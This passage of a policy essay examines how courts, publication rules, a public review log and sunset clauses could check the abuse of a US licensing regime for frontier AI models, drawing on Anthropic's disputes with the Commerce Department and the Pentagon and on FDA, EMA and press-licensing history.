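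The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in early 2000, before those judges ruled. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the decision doesn't bind other courts, and they read it narrowly, as protecting Snuffle because Bernstein used it to communicate with other researchers.

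Other courts took different views. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but that judges should also consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a judge in Washington, D.C., upheld export restrictions on a disk of encryption code, even though anyone could export a printed book containing the same code.

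### Whether an AI model is protected speech

Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects a model's training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not its weights. The weights serve as instructions for a machine, and nobody uses them to express an idea to another person.

They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, much as they protect what people write with other tools. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, adds that listeners have rights too, which is why Americans may receive foreign propaganda. Peter Salib, another law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the model's outputs are not protected. Courts have barely begun to decide this question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

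Whether models or their outputs are protected may matter less for a capability-only licence than either side suggests. Mark and Scher think a licensing law with adequate procedural safeguards would probably survive either way. (Scher works at MIRI, which wants strong controls.) They consider a ban on publishing AI research much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

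The free speech argument would be strongest against an official who refused to license a model because of the opinions in its answers. The developer could argue that the official was censoring both the people who use the model and the people who read those answers.

### How far judges defer to the agency

Until 2024, judges usually had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a rule called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

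Suppose the law lets an agency refuse a license because of "catastrophic risk", and an official decides that this includes political unrest. Under *Chevron*, a judge who thought this reading was reasonable but wrong might have had to accept it. After *Loper Bright*, the judge can reject it. This makes it harder for an agency to expand its own powers, for example by stretching a definition to cover university laboratories.

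The decision is much less useful against favouritism in testing. Whether a particular model's safeguards are adequate is mainly a question of fact, and judges still defer to agencies on technical facts. Congress can also expressly let the agency define "adequate safeguards", in which case the judge will mostly check that the agency stayed within that grant of discretion and reasoned sensibly.

Mark and Scher see a difficulty for the agency too. Courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance, so an agency that adapted an old statute to a new danger would be vulnerable in court. The usual procedure for writing rules may also be too slow for AI. Congress would have to spell out a flexible power in advance, which would make the power easier for the agency to use but also to abuse.

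In national security cases, courts restore much of the deference to agencies that *Loper Bright* removed. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the D.C. Circuit interpreted the statute for itself but gave the government "more deference" on national security assessments, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in that case.

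### The exemption for export controls

Export-control decisions get even more protection. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets courts set aside federal decisions that are arbitrary, unsupported by evidence or contrary to law. In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress exempted export-control functions from those provisions and from the requirement to let the public comment on new rules. Export-control decisions often involve secret intelligence and diplomacy, and a slow decision may allow a shipment to leave. These reasons for the exemption apply better to physical goods such as missile parts than to a chatbot's answers.

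The exemption prevents a company from making the most natural challenge to the June order, that it was arbitrary. A company can still sue on constitutional grounds. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce punished it for publicly criticizing the government, or denied it a fair chance to respond, as in *Ralls*. Some evidence suggested retaliation. Rozenshtein reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order, and that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Lutnick, not Hegseth, signed the order, and Anthropic would have had to show a connection between the two.

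A company can also argue that officials acted entirely outside their statutory powers, for example because using a model may not be an export at all. But it must show much more than that the agency misread the statute, so a judge could think Commerce was wrong about what an export is and still be unable to overturn the order. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described this kind of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. *Loper Bright* may not help much, because it mainly interpreted court-review provisions that don't apply here because of the exemption.

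Anthropic could also have ignored the letter and challenged it if the government prosecuted. A criminal violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would want to test the theory that way.

The only lawsuit came from the customer with employees in Canada, the legal-software company Legion LegalTech. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also relied on a law that protects "informational materials" from economic sanctions, but Harvard Law Review explains that this protection is in a different statute from the one Lutnick cited.

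Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether the order was legal. Even if Legion had continued, the court might have dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a challenge by an arms maker, U.S. Ordnance, against the State Department as moot and also threw out the lower court's opinion. A government that expects to lose can therefore withdraw an order before the ruling and keep the power to use again. Congress could reduce this problem by letting developers claim compensation for unlawful orders, because a claim for money survives after the order ends.

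### Two rulings on the "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic behaved very differently in its dispute with the Pentagon. On 27 February 2026, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on military use, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown (2026) explained that Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

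In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, after 17 days. Her final ruling on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that an official wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The Pentagon also tried to keep negotiating a contract with the company immediately afterwards, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not ban its contractors from all business with Anthropic to make an example of a critic.

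The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the government.

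| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. The government had no real basis for expecting sabotage | Yes. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves, and its motives don't matter |
| Was this retaliation for speech? | Yes | No. The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
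| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No. It should have had one beforehand | Yes. A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to include openly controlling how a product works. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

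For anyone designing an AI licence, the more worrying disagreement between the two courts is over the retaliation claim. They disagreed about why the government acted, even though the evidence of hostility was unusually good because Hegseth and the president had attacked Anthropic in public. A licensing official who disliked a developer would probably say less, leaving a court with weaker evidence.

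Neither case is over. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it lost, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force.

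### Why Anthropic negotiated in June

Three months after suing the Pentagon, Anthropic chose to negotiate over the Commerce order. The legal differences alone might explain this. Lin had decided several of Anthropic's claims against the Pentagon under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the export-control exemption would have ruled out such claims against the Commerce order. Rozenshtein also thought the supply chain label had a weaker legal basis than the export order.

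The Pentagon's label threatened a large amount of Anthropic's business, but the company could still sell Claude to most of its customers while it sued. The June order, by contrast, took its two newest models away from everyone. Commerce could lift the order at any time, while a judge might take weeks and then refuse to block it. Rozenshtein noted that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban might damage confidence in the American AI industry.

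The table compares what happened with two alternatives. It assumes that Anthropic would have sued on Monday 15 June and that ARI's fixed period for a ruling is seven days. The injunction dates are based on the pace of Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon.

| Procedure | What ends the order | Date | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual events | Commerce lifts it after negotiations | 30 June | 18 |
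| 72-hour rule, no petition | It lapses at 5:21 p.m. on Monday | 15 June | 3 |
| 72-hour rule, petition but no ruling | It lapses seven days after the petition | 22 June | 10 |
| Injunction at the California pace | A judge suspends it 17 days after Anthropic sues | 2 July | 20 |
| Request for a stay at the Washington pace | Nothing, because the judges refuse after 30 days | Still in force on 15 July | At least 33 |

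Anthropic did better by negotiating than it would have by winning an injunction at the California pace. A lawsuit might have worked faster, since a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two in an emergency. But Anthropic would have been asking a judge to release a model that the government called a national-security danger, when neither the judge nor the public had seen the technical evidence.

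The 72-hour rule would have helped most if Commerce had been unable to justify its order. Officials would have had one weekend to turn the verbal evidence they had given Anthropic into a court filing. If they had good evidence, they could have petitioned on Monday and kept the models offline while the judge considered the petition. If the judge agreed, the order might have lasted longer than 18 days.

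For the rule to work, Congress would have to close the export-control route and stop officials from issuing a new order on the same facts every 72 hours.

### Whether firms sue a regulator they will meet again

All these procedures, except a duty on the agency to sue, work only if a developer is willing to take the government to court. Drug companies rarely sue when the Food and Drug Administration refuses to approve a drug. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes much of the agency's influence to its control over companies' future products. A company with ten more drugs in development has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the agency. Doing another study and applying again is also easier than suing.

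Vanda Pharmaceuticals is an exception and has sued the FDA repeatedly. The FDA first declined to approve Vanda's sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag in 2019. In August 2025, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had wrongly denied the company a hearing. That ruling took six years and gave Vanda only another chance to argue its case, so it is unlikely to encourage other companies to sue.

Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes sued the FDA in large numbers after it refused their products. Many were small companies that would have to close if they couldn't sell those products, so they had little reason to stay on good terms with the agency. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court largely sided with the agency. An AI start-up with only one model might be just as willing to sue, if it could afford a lawyer. A large developer that plans a new release every few months is more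 like a drug company, because it would have to keep dealing with its regulator.

Cary Coglianese's *Litigating within Relationships* (1996) complicates this explanation. It found that the organisations that dealt most often with the Environmental Protection Agency also sued it most, and that both sides treated litigation as a normal part of bargaining. But those cases mostly concerned general rules, which trade associations can challenge on behalf of all their members. A licence refusal concerns one company's model, so an association cannot easily hide who is complaining.

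Companies may also avoid court even when they have an excellent case. In 2025 President Trump issued or threatened orders against large law firms whose lawyers or clients he disliked. Four firms sued, and all four won before trial judges. Nine others made deals, despite having some of the best litigators in the country, and promised a total of about $940 million in free legal work.

The number of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence of how fairly a regulator behaves. Companies might rarely sue because they think its decisions are reasonable, or because they are afraid of it. Anthropic's two choices fit either explanation. It sued after the Pentagon had already ended their relationship, and it negotiated with a department that could also restrict its next model.

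Anthropic's option of making the agency sue deals with this reluctance most directly, because a developer would only have to defend itself. The developer could still give in and settle, perhaps by offering an unrelated concession. Antitrust law partly addresses this problem. Since 1974, when the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust lawsuit with a court-enforced agreement, it has had to publish the proposed terms, invite comments and ask a judge to decide whether they serve the public interest. Judges seldom reject these settlements. But under a similar rule for AI, an official who wanted a data centre in return for dropping a case would have to put that in the agreement or hide it from the court.

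## Publishing decisions and the reasons for them

A court can review a decision only if somebody challenges it, and developers often have good reasons not to. If a licensing body has to publish its decisions, rivals, journalists and legislators can look for misuse even when the developer doesn't object. Their ability to find it depends on which records the body publishes.

### What each record would expose

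| Record | Misuse it could expose | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and any conditions | Approval in return for an unrelated concession | Journalists and rival developers |
| The reasons | Refusal over a model's opinions, or over a risk outside the law's list | Lawyers and free-speech groups |
| The evidence | A harsher test for a critic than for an ally | Rival developers and outside researchers |
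| Votes and dissents | Refusal on party lines | Legislators |
| Contacts with politicians and applicants | Political favours, or lobbying by incumbents against a start-up | Journalists |
| Approval rates and waiting times | Delay, or a gradual spread to smaller developers | Start-ups and Congress's auditors |

To expose trades such as approval in return for a data centre, the law could require the licensing body to list every commitment the developer made during the review, including any officially unrelated to it. An official who left one out would then be breaking the law.

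Publishing votes is informative only if the body has several members. If one cabinet secretary decides alone, the body could instead publish the testers' written recommendation, so that everyone can see when the secretary overruled the testers.

Under an existing FCC rule, people who privately lobby the agency about a pending matter must usually put a summary in the public file within two business days. Officials and lobbyists can evade such a rule by not writing anything down, but then each has to trust the other to keep quiet.

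### Drug refusals that the FDA kept secret

When the Food and Drug Administration decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. Until 2025 the agency usually released such a letter only if it later approved the drug. In the meantime, the public had to rely on the company's account.

Companies' press releases about rejected drugs left out most of the FDA's objections. *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015) reported that six FDA employees compared 61 rejection letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 objections, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who received the drug, but only one press release mentioned this. Companies issued no press release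 for 18% of the letters, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015).

Companies disclosed even less when the FDA rejected an application as too incomplete to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies had disclosed 16 of 103 refusal letters, and only 35 of the 644 reasons in them. Companies whose shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, which may explain much of the gap. A privately owned AI start-up would face less pressure to disclose a refusal publicly.

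The FDA's own staff ran both studies, and the agency had an interest in showing that companies were unreliable. But checking whether a press release mentions an objection leaves limited room for bias. The studies also tested only whether the companies were candid, so they don't show whether the agency was fair. They do suggest that an honest AI body would benefit from publishing its reasons too. A developer whose model failed a biological test could claim that the government was punishing it for its politics, and nobody could check that claim if the reasons were secret.

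### The FDA's change of policy

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters, all about drugs it had since approved. Wicks and Butler pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (2025) that most of the letters were already public. The FDA went further in September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly.

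Publication led at least one company to disclose more. In July 2026 the drug company Ascelia announced that the FDA had declined to approve its dye for MRI scans, saying only that the agency had asked for more clinical data and documents. Days after the FDA published its rejection letter, Ascelia gave details and disputed the agency's view that a second reading of the scans might have been biased, according to PharmaVoice. Outsiders could then compare the two sides' arguments.

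The policy has been unstable, however. In April 2026 an unnamed company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing the letters, arguing that publication was unlawful and that companies should at least get notice and 10 days to object, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). The agency paused publication, then released 14 more letters on 10 July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused*. In October a senior official repeated the agency's commitment to openness in FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Six weeks later the agency appeared to have paused publication again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

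Some of this trouble comes from weak legal authority. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. The commissioner who championed the policy asked Congress for explicit authority in April, but he has since left. An AI law should therefore require publication by a fixed deadline, because if publication is only a policy, an official who opposes it can suspend it just before an embarrassing refusal.

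### Published refusals in Europe

European law leaves the European Medicines Agency much less choice about publishing. The agency publishes an assessment report on every application, whether granted or refused, after removing commercially confidential information, according to EUPATI's *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)*. The report must include a summary that the public can understand. For a refusal, the agency also publishes questions and answers on the Friday after its expert committee meets, according to EMA's *What we publish on medicines and when*.

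In December 2021, a European Medicines Agency committee recommended refusing aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that the FDA had approved against its advisers' vote. The European agency published the committee's reasons the next day. The manufacturer withdrew its application the following April.

The European Medicines Agency publishes approvals and refusals in a similar form, so outsiders can check whether it refused one company's drug for a weakness it excused in another's. The FDA's older practice made this difficult, because outsiders could read its detailed reviews of drugs it approved but not of those it didn't. Companies have kept applying in Europe, which is some evidence that publishing refusals doesn't deter applicants, although few drug companies could afford to ignore so large a market.

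### Secrecy in export licensing

The US Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications and decisions from the public unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The department does publish totals and average processing times. A congressional committee can obtain individual files if its chair or senior minority member requests them, but it usually can't publish information the applicant supplied in confidence.

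There are good reasons to keep licensing decisions confidential in ordinary cases. An application to export chipmaking equipment names the customer and describes the product, which is useful information for a competitor. A published refusal might also reveal what American intelligence agencies know about the customer. These reasons hardly apply to the June order, which cut off a chatbot for all its users.

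The rule protects applicants' business secrets, but it also shields officials from scrutiny, because nobody outside can compare how they treated similar companies. It doesn't stop a company from describing its own case, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. But a company that is still negotiating may think it wiser to say nothing.

### What an AI body can't safely publish

An AI licensing body would have better reasons than the FDA to withhold some of its evidence, such as classified test results or a working jailbreak for a model already on sale. A developer's weights and training methods are trade secrets, but officials would rarely need to reveal them to explain why they refused a license.

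Refusals are in one respect easier to explain than approvals, because describing a model's weaknesses does less harm if the model was never released. But jailbreaks often work on several models, so the body should still keep the exact prompts secret. It could publish which risk it tested, the version of the test, the number of attempts, how many succeeded and the limit the model had to meet. Attackers might learn even from this that repeated attempts can work.

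The FDA's letters show how redaction can make published reasons nearly useless. Federal law requires the agency to remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information, according to FDA's *Complete Response Letters*. Wicks and Butler (2025) found in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the agency left its objections to clinical evidence mostly readable but blacked out most of its objections to product quality. When it refused Galderma's competitor to Botox over factory problems, it removed so much that the company's own announcement was more informative, as PharmaVoice noted.

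An official with a bad motive would prefer to give a reason that the public can't check. At an AI licensing body, that would probably be a security reason. For example, the public would learn that a critic's model had failed a cybersecurity test, but the body would redact the evidence.

Redaction also takes time. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said staffing, not industry objections, had stopped him from releasing the letters. This should be a smaller problem for AI, because a body that reviews 20 models a year has only 20 decisions to redact.

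### Ways to publish part of the evidence

Anthropic would let developers redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, public safety, model security or national security, or to comply with the law. They could remove only as much as necessary and would have to note the nature of each redaction. Readers should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk from the public version as from the full report.

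Under Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator would read a developer's full risk report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. These are good rules, but Anthropic proposes no equivalent for the agency's decisions. Congress could apply the same rules to the agency. If the agency had to sue to block a model, its court filings would also normally be public.

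ARI relies more on confidential filings. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and within four business days of any major change. Freedom of Information Act exemptions would protect the trade secrets in these filings. The public would get summaries of only the parts about safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual report that combines the developers' figures. Combined figures don't work well for so few companies. If only two developers reported a figure, each could subtract its own from the total to find the other's, while the public would know only the total.

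Delayed release suits information that is dangerous for a limited time. The body could keep a jailbreak secret until the developer had fixed it, or for a fixed period such as 90 days, as many security researchers do with software flaws. But publishing serves little purpose after a delay as long as the FDA's, because a frontier model would be obsolete by then. Chahal and colleagues found that when the FDA released its letters rejecting incomplete applications, it did so a median of 34 months after sending them.

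The body also shouldn't delay publishing a whole decision because of a dispute over redactions. The European Food Safety Authority published *Safety evaluation of the food enzyme β‐fructofuranosidase* with passages blacked out at the applicant's request, before ruling on that request. It can restore the passages later if it rejects the request. The FDA petition would have the dispute settled before the decision is released, which would let applicants delay publication.

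Legislators could read the full file in private. This works best if the minority party can request it on its own, as in export law, because the president's allies may not want to read it. But legislators who can't repeat what they read will struggle to persuade anyone else that something is wrong. States might also check one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. An official would find it harder to misrepresent a report that officials from the other party had also read.

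An outside reviewer with a security clearance could say more in public. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government, can read secret intelligence and publishes reports on how the government uses its powers. A similar reviewer for AI could confirm that the blacked-out test results exist and support the refusal. The president could still dismiss an inconvenient reviewer. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, and left it without a quorum.

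### A public log of model reviews

Publishing decisions doesn't expose applications that officials ignore, because there is no decision to publish. To expose them, the licensing body would need a public log listing each application from the day it arrives. The United States has no such log, and even the review framework finished in August 2026 remains unpublished. Outsiders know how long Anthropic and OpenAI waited that summer only from company statements and press reports.

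Developers might object that a log would warn rivals about a coming launch. Drug companies seem to worry little about this, since they disclosed 222 of 249 new drug applications that the FDA kept confidential, according to CSPI's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*. AI developers may care more because their products go out of date faster. The log could therefore identify each developer by a code for the first 60 days and by name after that, so that only an unusually long review would reveal an unreleased model.

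To show whether one developer waits longer than others, and why, the log would need:

- the developer, the model, and whether it is new or an update;
- the dates when the developer applied and the body accepted the application as complete;
- each request for more information, with the dates of the request and the reply;
- the version of each test, the number of attempts, and the dates when testing began and ended;
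- the testers' recommendation and its date;
- any consultation with another department, with its dates;
- the decision, its date, the votes and any conditions;
- every contact about the application from politicians or other companies.

The table gives invented numbers for five developers that each submitted one model in a year. Developer C's chief executive has criticised the president.

| Developer | Days spent waiting for the developer's replies | Days of testing | Days from the end of testing to the decision | Total days |
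|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 3 | 27 |
| B | 10 | 24 | 4 | 38 |
| C | 6 | 25 | 49 | 80 |
| D | 7 | 22 | 5 | 34 |
| E | 35 | 23 | 4 | 62 |

Publishing only the average wait of 48 days would hide the unusual delays. Each developer's total wait makes both C and E look badly treated, but E's review was slow because E took 35 days to answer questions. C answered quickly and its tests took about as long as everyone else's, but officials then took 49 days to decide, compared with three to five days for the other developers.

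Even so, these numbers can't show that politics caused the delay. If the order were random, C would still have the longest wait one year in five. The chance of C coming last two years running would be 1 in 25, which would be more suspicious if someone had picked out C in advance. But the chance that some developer comes last in both years is one in five, because it could be any of the five.

Having more models to compare is of limited help. If each developer submitted four models a year, the log would contain 20 reviews, but C's four might all be slow for the same innocent reason, such as badly organised paperwork.

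The size of C's delay is more suspicious than its rank, but four other reviews are too few to show how often an honest review has problems. C's model might have had an ability the testers had never seen, and officials might have spent the 49 days consulting the Energy Department. The log would show whether they had. If it showed no consultation, no further questions for C and two calls from the White House, journalists would know what to ask, and C's lawyers would have some evidence for a case.

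## Setting an expiry date

A public log might show that the licensing body is making one developer wait for political reasons, but Congress could still ignore it. Under a sunset clause, the body would end when its term ran out unless Congress renewed it.

### Who has to pass a law

Suppose the president uses the licensing body against critics, and most members of Congress come to regret creating it. Without a sunset clause, they have to pass a repeal through both chambers, which usually takes 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, the difficulty Justice Gorsuch raised in *Slaughter*. With a sunset clause, they can refuse to renew the body. A president who wants to keep the power then has to bargain with Congress, which can ask for limits in return. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes state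 sunset reviews as a similar bargaining tool, which legislatures can use to reduce the executive's influence over boards.

An expiry date also makes it easier to close a useful body. The body closes if either chamber fails to pass a renewal or the president vetoes it. In 2019 Colorado's legislature voted to keep licensing the managers of homeowners' associations, but the governor vetoed the bill and the licences expired. A president who found AI testing burdensome could close the AI licensing body the same way. A large developer that expected to be refused a licence would need to persuade only one chamber to block the renewal.

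### What expires, and when

Congress can put an expiry date on the whole law, on one power or on a single order. It can also require a review without an expiry date, but then the body keeps operating even if everyone ignores the review. The main AI proposals differ in which of these options they use.

| | What expires | When | Scheduled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | The whole regime | 9 years after enactment | Reviews of particular functions in the later years, and one of every function by Congress's auditors before the end |
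| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The testing programme | 7 years after enactment | A plan for permanent oversight, updated every year |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Emergency orders only | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | Rules for developers' safety plans every year, thresholds every 2 years, and a yearly audit report on the market for verifiers |

In the text from the U.S. Congress, the Hawley-Blumenthal clause ends "the program" after seven years but doesn't mention the separate ban on releasing a model without taking part in the programme. Under a literal reading, the ban would survive, and developers would have to join a programme that no longer existed. A court would probably avoid that reading, but Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence.

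The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would last until Congress repealed it, but its emergency orders would be temporary. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and less if the developer asked for a hearing. The Commerce Secretary couldn't issue another one against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding that the risk is imminent.

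These periods are long for an AI model. If Lutnick had issued his 12 June order under this bill and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the same day, the provisional order could have lasted until 19 July, and a final order issued that day could have run until 17 October. Commerce actually lifted the controls after 18 days. The bill also stops courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one follows, except to hear a claim that the Act is unconstitutional, so the expiry date would provide much of a developer's protection in the first few weeks.

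The bill would also permanently stop states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as safety disclosure and auditing, and ARI objects to the lack of a sunset. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would override state laws on model development for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress adds an expiry date to a federal licence, it should make any limit on the states expire at the same time. Otherwise the federal rules could lapse while the states remained unable to replace them.

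### A short term or a long one

Nine years is a long time in AI. Nine years before ARI published its blueprint, OpenAI hadn't released its first GPT model. But an expiry date is a clumsy way to keep technical rules current, because a regulator can revise its tests every year without asking Congress. Both ARI and the FRONTIER Act provide for regular updates. Whether officials should have the power to block models at all is a question for Congress, and the answer depends at least as much on how they have used that power as on how models have changed.

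That favours a short term. Suppose ARI's plan became law in January 2027, and a president who took office in January 2029 abused it. The regime would run until January 2036, seven years into what could be an eight-year presidency. With a three-year term, Congress would have to vote on it again by January 2030, and then by January 2033.

Each renewal is also a chance for the law to lapse by accident. If every renewal had a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the body's work, the risk of a lapse by the end of year nine would be 10% with a single nine-year term and 27% with three-year terms. Given the FRONTIER Act's timetable for writing rules and licensing verifiers, reviewers working towards a three-year deadline might also have only a year of normal operation to judge. Good engineers may not leave an AI company for an agency that could close in two years, and a developer with a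 risky model might hold it back until the law expired.

The parts of a licensing system should probably expire at different times. The power to block a model is the one officials can most easily turn against critics, so Congress could make it expire every three or four years and give the testers a longer term. If the blocking power lapsed, the government would still have people who could examine a model and warn the public about it.

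Even a very short term does not prevent abuse before the expiry date. The Mercatus Center mentions the Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798 as early American legislation with a termination clause. The Sedition Act made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the president or Congress. President John Adams's party used it to prosecute opposition editors, and it expired on the last day of his term, before the opposition could use it against them.

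### English press licensing

England's Licensing Act of 1662 required printers to get an official's approval before publishing. It also limited the number of master printers and gave wide powers to the Stationers' Company, the London book trade's guild. The Act was temporary, and Parliament renewed it several times. When it lapsed in 1679 during a political crisis, the judges advised Charles II that he could suppress unlicensed news on his own authority. He did so by proclamation the next year. Parliament revived the Act in 1685.

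In 1695 the House of Commons left the Act out of a bill to renew expiring laws. The House of Lords put it back, but the Commons rejected the change. The Commons gave mostly practical reasons, such as the Stationers' monopoly, the licensers' fees and delays to imported books. Some members had expected to pass a different law on printing, but that bill ran out of time. Later attempts to bring back licensing also failed. Authors and printers no longer needed permission to publish, though the government could still prosecute them for seditious libel.

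The Lords wanted to keep licensing, so the Commons couldn't have repealed it alone. But the Act had an expiry date, and both houses had to agree to renew it. Either house could therefore end it by refusing, even without agreement on what should come next.

Florida's regulation of trucking ended in a similar way in 1980. The state Senate passed a bill to keep a lighter form of regulation, and the House passed one to end rate control the following January. The House then failed to appoint negotiators, and the whole trucking law expired on 1 July, although neither chamber had voted for exactly that result.

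### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and it approved none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and often charged far less for similar distances.

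The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and its power over domestic fares a year later. The board closed at the end of 1984, and the Transportation Department took over its remaining work. The FAA continued to certify aircraft as safe.

The deliberate political decision came first, although the abolition is often described as a sunset. Senate hearings in 1975 had publicised the board's record, and its chairman from 1977, the economist Alfred Kahn, was already letting airlines compete more freely when Congress voted to abolish the system. The dates mainly made the decision hard to reverse, because an airline that wanted its protection back would have needed Congress to pass a new law. The board had had no expiry date for the previous 40 years, and it's unclear that one would have helped while the established airlines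 were content with the system and few legislators were interested in it.

### State reviews that renew almost everything

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976. About 36 states eventually had one, but about half of those later repealed or suspended it (Thornton and Timmons, *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, 2015). South Carolina abandoned sunset reviews in 1998 after finding that they cost much more than they brought in (Center for Effective Government, *Sunset Commissions*, 2006). Alabama's legislature took on so many reviews at once that it couldn't examine most agencies seriously.

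States closed 271 boards and agencies in the first six years, but only 54 more by January 1989. Legislatures had probably started with the bodies that nobody would defend.

Texas has one of the strongest surviving sunset systems. It has conducted 603 reviews since 1977, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to 7% of reviews, and abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work. The 7% figure slightly understates the risk of abolition, because some reviews concern bodies that the process can't abolish. The commission reports that these made up nine of the 12 bodies under review in the 2024–25 round.

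The state's prison department formally faced abolition in that round, but the legislature continued it for 12 years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). Nobody expected Texas to close its prisons, and an AI licensing body that had just kept a dangerous model off the market would be almost as safe from abolition.

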